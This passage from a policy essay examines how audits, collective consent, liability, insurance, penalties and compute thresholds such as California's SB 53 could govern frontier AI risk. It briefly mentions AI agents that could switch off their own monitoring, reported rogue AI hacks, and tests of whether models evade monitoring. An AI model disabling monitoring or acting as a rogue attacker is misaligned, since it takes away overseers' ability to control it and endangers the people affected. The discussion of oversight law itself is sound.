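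The National Law Review's summary of the Illinois Act says that an audit must assess the developer's internal controls and whether it is in "substantial compliance", but mentions no right of access to logs, staff or weights. The developer publishes a redacted report, and the summary suggests that officials also receive the redacted version. If so, the state would have trouble telling whether a redaction protected a trade secret or hid an embarrassing failure.

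Steamboat inspectors had better access. The 1852 Act let them order a boat into motion to test it and question witnesses under oath when investigating an engineer or pilot. An AI law could give auditors similar powers. It could also require an equivalent of the locked steam gauge, such as a log that neither the developer's staff nor its AI agents can edit. Such a log would be particularly useful at a company like OpenAI, which has disclosed that its agents could turn monitoring off.

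### People who never use the model

Consent works badly for people whom an AI system might harm but who never deal with the company. A patient can avoid the risks of an experimental drug by refusing it, but refusing to use a chatbot doesn't protect anyone from a pandemic that a criminal starts with its help. The company also doesn't know whom to ask for consent.

If everyone at risk had to agree, a single refusal would block the project. No airline could operate under that rule, because aeroplanes put the people beneath them in slight danger. But a model that gave each of 300 million people a one-in-a-million chance of dying would kill 300 people on average, which is too serious to ignore.

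Many people therefore argue that a vote, by an elected legislature or in a referendum, has to stand in for individual consent to the risk. A company should not impose a serious danger on strangers just because it expects the benefits to be larger, since it keeps much of the profit while they bear much of the danger. A vote at least gives people at risk an equal say. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, similarly calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely.

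There are precedents for collective consent. In November 1978 Austrians voted by a narrow majority not to start up a finished nuclear power plant at Zwentendorf, and it never opened. American rules on emergency medicine require less than a vote. Researchers may test a treatment on unconscious patients without consent, but only after consulting the local community and publicising the study. In one trial of artificial blood in the 2000s, people who objected could wear a bracelet telling ambulance crews not to include them. Individuals can't opt out of a pandemic that way, so for AI the collective decision matters more.

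One practical advantage of consent is that a missing signature is easy to check, and the person who did not sign can complain. Authorisation by vote loses this advantage, but a legislature can restore some of it by requiring a licence for the dangerous activity, because a missing licence is just as easy to check.

The most serious objection is that a majority can't consent on behalf of a minority. If a model would make 60% of voters richer and endanger the other 40%, the majority might approve it. Defenders can answer that constitutions already limit what majorities may do, and that the law could cap the risk to any individual and require compensation, though compensation is little use if the danger is that everyone dies.

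Voters may also never have decided whether to accept the risk. Most people vote for a party because of taxes or healthcare, not AI, and a legislature that has passed no law on a risk has not obviously approved it. The philosopher David Hume made a similar objection in 1748 to the idea that people consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. A referendum on a specific project would avoid this problem, but voters would depend heavily on the developers for information about the risk.

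National votes also leave out foreigners and future generations. Austrians rejected nuclear power at home, but in 2000 the Czech Republic started a plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, despite large Austrian protests. A vote in the United States on a dangerous AI model would exclude about 96% of the world's population. An international agreement could give other countries a say, though many of the governments that signed it would not be democracies.

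## Can these regimes reach harms that are widely spread and change quickly?

AI may cause diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people or causes that no single victim or culprit is easy to identify. A flaw in a chatbot might cost millions of users a small amount each, or several companies' models might contribute to the same disaster. The parents at Alder Hey, by contrast, knew whose organs were missing and could find out who had taken them. AI also changes quickly, so a new model may be dangerous in a way the law's wording doesn't cover.

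### Many small harms

Suppose a chatbot that gives financial advice has a flaw that costs each of 20 million users $2. The total harm is $40 million, but few people would notice the loss and nobody would hire a lawyer over it. Self-regulation handles this sort of harm worst, because such losses, like routine pollution from a chemical plant, neither hurt the company nor embarrass its industry. Statutes without penalties do almost as badly, because they rely on lawsuits and bad publicity, which usually start with a complaint.

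Combining many small claims into one lawsuit helps only sometimes. In 2011 and 2012 Google got around privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser to track people for advertising. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued in England on behalf of more than four million iPhone users. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021) the UK Supreme Court stopped the case because he had not tried to show what damage each user had suffered. In the United States, Google agreed in 2012 to pay the Federal Trade Commission a civil penalty of $22.5 million over the same tracking. The commission alleged that Google had misled users in breach of an earlier order, so it didn't need to prove what any of them had lost.

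Civil penalties are therefore the best of the four options for small, scattered harms. A criminal offence need not have a victim either, but few prosecutors would go to trial over losses of $2.

Some harms show up only in statistics. If a million of a chatbot's users would fall for a scam every year anyway, and its bad advice raises the number to 1,010,000, nobody can tell who the extra 10,000 are. Only the developer may have enough data to notice the increase. Reports of individual incidents would not reveal it, so the law would have to make developers measure and report how often such harms happen, or let outside researchers study their records.

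### Many contributors

A criminal might use one company's model to find a flaw in a hospital's software, another's to write the attack and a third's to trick an employee into revealing a password. Each developer could say, perhaps correctly, that the criminal would otherwise have used a rival's model.

Criminal law is the least suited to harms that are widely spread and change quickly. For an offence that requires harm, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant caused it, and a jury can't find a company partly guilty. Offences based on risky conduct avoid this problem, as do civil penalties for skipping a required test.

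Civil courts that award damages have more room to divide responsibility. From the 1940s until 1971, many pregnant American women took a drug called DES to prevent miscarriage, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. About 200 companies had made the drug, and a daughter often couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let daughters in this position sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and held each company liable in proportion to its market share.

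DES was much the same whoever made it, but AI models differ a lot in how readily they help criminals. Suppose three developers have equal numbers of users, and their models comply with 1%, 9% and 40% of requests for help with hacking. If a court divided $10 million of harm by market share, each developer would pay about $3.3 million. If it divided the harm in proportion to how often the models comply, they would pay $200,000, $1.8 million and $8 million, which would give each developer a reason to improve its safeguards. But the court would need reliable tests of all three models, and the criminal may have used a version that no longer exists.

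Courts could also award damages in proportion to the probability that the defendant caused the harm. In the earlier example, a skipped safety test caused five of every 15 attacks on hospitals, and the usual rule would give the hospitals nothing. If each attack cost $9 million, proportional liability would give each of the 15 hospitals $3 million. Ten hospitals would receive too much and five too little, but the developer would pay $45 million in total, which is the full cost of the five extra attacks.

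Courts have mostly treated such rules as exceptions. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, made one in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002) for workers who had breathed asbestos dust under several employers and could not show whose dust had caused their cancer. Making AI developers pay in proportion to the risk they create would probably require a statute. A public nuisance claim, like California's against OpenAI, is another way to reach widespread harm.

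### When a company cannot pay for the harm

Even a developer that clearly caused a disaster may be unable to pay for the damage. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell showed that such a defendant takes too little care because it ignores any harm beyond what it could pay.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a developer has assets of $50 billion. A safeguard that costs $300 million a year would halve the annual chance of catastrophe, from 0.2% to 0.1%. Call the safeguard's cost C, the reduction in the chance of catastrophe d, the harm h and the developer's assets A. If the developer is strictly liable and cares only about money, it buys the safeguard when

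C < d × (the smaller of A and h)

The safeguard is worth 0.1% of $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, to society. It is worth only 0.1% of $50 billion, or $50 million, to the developer, so the developer doesn't buy it. Doubling the damages would make no difference, because the developer couldn't pay the original amount. The developer would buy the safeguard only if its assets exceeded $300 billion.

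A negligence rule does somewhat better here than strict liability, provided the court can tell what reasonable care was. A developer that buys the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing if the catastrophe happens anyway. Buying it removes the whole 0.2% chance of losing everything, so any developer with more than $150 billion would buy it.

A developer's market value overstates what victims could collect. Much of that value is expected future profit, and investors would stop expecting it if the company's model had just caused a catastrophe.

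**Insurance.** A legislature could require every frontier developer to insure itself against the full $1 trillion. An insurer would then charge a developer without the safeguard about $1 billion more a year, so buying the safeguard would save the developer money. But no insurer could pay a $1 trillion claim. The broker Aon estimated that all the world's reinsurers, which insure insurers, together had about $715 billion in capital at the end of 2024. Insurers also have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a premium.

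Smaller policies would give developers less financial reason to adopt the safeguard. With $20 billion of cover, it would reduce the premium by only about $20 million, though an insurer might refuse to cover a developer that didn't use it. Cover for American nuclear operators is similarly limited. Their own insurance and the shared fund together provide roughly $16 billion for an accident, and Congress would decide what to do about any damage above that amount.

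In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court should add punitive damages for the larger risk. If doing without the safeguard also creates a 5% chance of such an accident each year, damages of $20 billion, which the developer could afford, would cost it $1 billion a year on average. That matches the extra expected harm. But a jury would have to estimate how close the accident came to catastrophe, developers would have a strong reason to hide near misses, and the first accident might be the catastrophe itself.

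**Penalties for risky conduct.** A regulator could penalise the developer for lacking the safeguard, even if nothing went wrong. If the regulator had a 50% chance of noticing, a $700 million penalty would cost the developer $350 million on average, more than the safeguard costs. The developer could pay the full penalty from its assets.

This approach requires officials to know which safeguards are worth having. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell argued that liability is better when companies know more about their risks than the state does, and that regulation is better when companies can't pay for the harm or may escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI. Officials could start with precautions that are easy to judge, such as whether a test environment leaks.

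**Personal liability.** An executive with a $100 million fortune loses only $100,000 on average from an extra 0.1% chance of losing all of it. Prison works even against someone with no money, but a 0.1% chance of a 20-year sentence averages out to about a week in prison. People may fear prison much more than this calculation suggests. Still, a threat that applies only after a very rare event is weak against anyone who expects the event not to happen. Personal liability would deter more if it applied to the decision to skip the safeguard, where the chance of punishment might be one in five.

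### British embryo law and the clones it did not mention

Criminal law has the most trouble covering technology that a rule's wording didn't anticipate, because judges are reluctant to stretch a statute to convict someone. In the 1920s William McBoyle had a stolen aeroplane flown from Illinois to Oklahoma. Federal law made it a crime to take a stolen "motor vehicle" across state lines, and defined the term to include any self-propelled vehicle not designed to run on rails. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because people ordinarily understood "vehicle" to mean something that moved on land. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

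British embryo law faced a similar problem within a decade. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978. In 1984 a committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended licensing by a statutory body. Two medical organisations set up a voluntary licensing authority the following year, and Parliament replaced it with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

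The Act combined criminal offences with a regulator. Anyone who created, kept or used a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority risked two years in prison. The authority could not license some activities, such as keeping an embryo for more than 14 days, and these carried up to ten years. The Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete".

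In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, by replacing the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with one from an adult sheep's cell. Because no fertilisation took place, the same procedure with human cells might not produce an embryo under the Act. The Act prohibited replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but that ban did not cover unfertilised eggs.

Bruno Quintavalle, acting for the anti-abortion ProLife Alliance, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover cloned human embryos. The judge agreed on 15 November 2001. In theory, scientists could then clone human embryos without a licence. This was the opposite of what the ProLife Alliance wanted, but the ruling put pressure on Parliament to act. Within three weeks, Parliament passed an emergency law that made it a crime to place a cloned embryo in a woman but did not regulate cloning for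 research.

The government won on appeal, first in the Court of Appeal and then in the House of Lords, in *R (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2003). Lord Bingham, the senior judge, thought the words about fertilisation showed when an embryo gained the Act's protection, not how it had to be made. He reasoned that Parliament had wanted to regulate live human embryos outside the body, and could not have meant to leave some out because of a technique it didn't know about. He added that this kind of reading had limits. A court could apply an old law about dogs to animals that people only later came to regard as dogs, but not to cats.

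The result was sensible, but nobody in the case was facing prison. A court can close a gap for the future by reading a statute broadly, but that reading is hard to defend as a basis for punishing someone who acted while the law was in doubt. A scientist who had cloned an embryo without a licence in December 2001, for example, could have pointed out that a High Court judge had just read the Act as allowing it.

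Parliament rewrote the definition of an embryo in 2008 to include an egg undergoing any process capable of producing an embryo. It also let ministers extend the definition as science advanced, if both Houses approved. In 2023 researchers reported using stem cells, without egg or sperm, to grow structures that closely resembled human embryos about two weeks old. It was unclear whether the law covered them. British scientists published a voluntary code of practice for this research in 2024, so the field had partly returned to self-regulation 39 years after the first voluntary authority was set up.

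### How much computing power is enough

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model by a number, which avoids the kind of argument that arises over the meaning of a word like "embryo". The model must be trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations a computer performs. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Reinforcement learning trains a model to solve problems and act as an assistant by rewarding good results.

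Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, its threshold of 10^26 operations was already missing important models. On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that.

Anthropic and California appear to count the main stages of training in the same way, so the gap in coverage is real. A LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports that someone clarified on Twitter that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. If Kaplan's figure had covered only the original training, a model that used 0.8 × 10^26 operations there and 0.3 × 10^26 in reinforcement learning would have been below the threshold by his count and above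 it by California's.

Smaller differences could still matter. If a developer builds a new model by training an old one further, SB 53 adds the old model's operations to the total. It doesn't mention the computing used to generate artificial training data, which the EU AI Act counts. SB 53 also counts an 8-bit calculation and a more precise 16-bit one as one operation each, so the same total can represent quite different amounts of work.

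SB 53 probably still applies to Anthropic. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" allows for the company's largest models having used more than 10^26 operations. Training a single model above that threshold subjects a company of Anthropic's size to the law's main duties. But the required safety framework and pre-release reports have to cover only frontier models, meaning those above the threshold, and the main categories of reportable incident are limited to them too. Anthropic could release a highly capable Claude model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations without giving California anything. It publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but for those below the threshold this is a voluntary commitment that it could drop.

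A developer that never exceeded the threshold would have no duties under SB 53, however capable its models were. The EU AI Act would cover more developers, because it presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, poses serious risks. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing such risks on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users.

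Any fixed compute threshold misses more capable models as training becomes more efficient. According to a guess in the same LessWrong reply, improvements in 2026 made each operation about three times as useful. If that happened every year, a model that needed 10^26 operations when SB 53 took effect in January 2026 would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later. California would still regulate the largest models, but models trained with far less compute than the threshold would have the abilities that had worried legislators.

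Measuring ability more directly is also difficult. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that developers set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Kaplan replied that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3.

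Kaplan preferred to combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the company. Combining checks is better science than relying on a single number, but it is a worse basis for a criminal offence because a developer learns the test results only after training the model.

### Keeping the rules current while giving fair warning

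Criminal law must give people fair warning of what it forbids. In *R v Rimmington* (2005) the House of Lords narrowed the old crime of public nuisance partly for this reason. The vague wording of the US superintelligence bill raises the same concern. Civil penalties need clear rules too, but courts tolerate more uncertainty when nobody can go to prison.

SB 53's wording failed in its first summer, when California said the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law's reporting rules (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Herbosch (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the same attack was reportable under the EU AI Act, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI itself later asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

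A legislature can write a broad duty that doesn't mention any particular technology. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Breaking that duty is a crime, and the same wording has covered machines invented since. Employers know roughly what the duty means because inspectors publish detailed guidance and courts have decided many cases. AI developers would at first have very little guidance and very few cases to go on, so an early conviction could surprise them.

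American competition law shows how to limit that danger. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade", and violations now carry up to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court rejected a claim that the act was too vague in *Nash v. United States* (1913). Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for flagrant conduct such as price-fixing, and the government brings civil suits in doubtful cases. AI law could similarly enforce a broad duty of care with civil penalties and criminalize only conduct that every developer knows is wrong, such as faking a test result.

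**Delegated rule-making.** Officials can usually change a regulation faster than a legislature can change a statute. The embryo authority did something similar when it allowed a couple to have embryos tested to find one that could become a tissue donor for their sick son, although the 1990 Act did not mention such testing. The campaigner Josephine Quintavalle challenged the decision, and in 2005 the House of Lords held that Parliament had left the choice to the authority.

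Delegated rules can also support prison sentences if officials publish them first. Illegal drug makers often alter a banned molecule slightly so that it is no longer on the list of banned substances. American law lets the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily after 30 days' notice, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991), the case of a couple who kept making a drug after it was banned this way. That notice would be too short for AI, because a developer could be months into a training run when officials lowered the threshold. A new criminal threshold should apply only to runs that start after officials announce it, while civil reporting duties could apply to existing models almost immediately.

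In November 2026 California's government proposed to delegate more. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommends that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards, and that officials be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* points out that the law will be difficult to draft, because it has to define AI research in a way that companies can't escape by relabelling the work. If an agent improves a developer's training software, for example, the developer could call that ordinary engineering. Officials may need to list particular activities and update the list.

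SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting with a report due by 1 January 2027. The department has to prefer definitions that let a developer know before training whether the law will apply to it, which is in effect a requirement of fair warning. But the department can only recommend changes. Wiblin notes that a law California passes in 2027 would not normally take effect until January 2028, so a threshold written in 2025 could remain in force for two years. The legislature can make a law take effect immediately only with a two-thirds majority in both houses.

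Annual review gives the clearest warning, because each change goes through the legislature in public, but it is the slowest of these remedies. It would work better if the department could lower the threshold itself, within limits set by the legislature. However, *Trust but Verify*, Carnegie's report on SB 53 (Ziosi, 2026), warns that a premature response can entrench ineffective policies, while delay leaves people exposed to serious risks.

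**Duties on companies.** A law can cover any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research, and apply its duties to everything the company builds. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and the proposed RAISE Act 2.0 uses a test of this kind. Such a law would cover Anthropic's most efficient models as well as its largest, including any it used only internally. The law can also easily give fair warning, because a company knows what it has spent and an accountant can check. A company might split up to stay below the limit, but the law can count affiliates' spending together, as SB 53 already does for revenue.

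A spending test will miss a small developer that produces a dangerous model cheaply, perhaps by modifying one that a larger company has published. *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. Lowering the spending threshold far enough to catch every such developer would place heavy duties on thousands of harmless companies. A narrower rule could instead apply to anyone, regardless of spending, who releases a model after tests show that it could help people make biological weapons. That rule would give fair warning to a developer that ran the tests, but a small developer might never run them unless the law also required it to.
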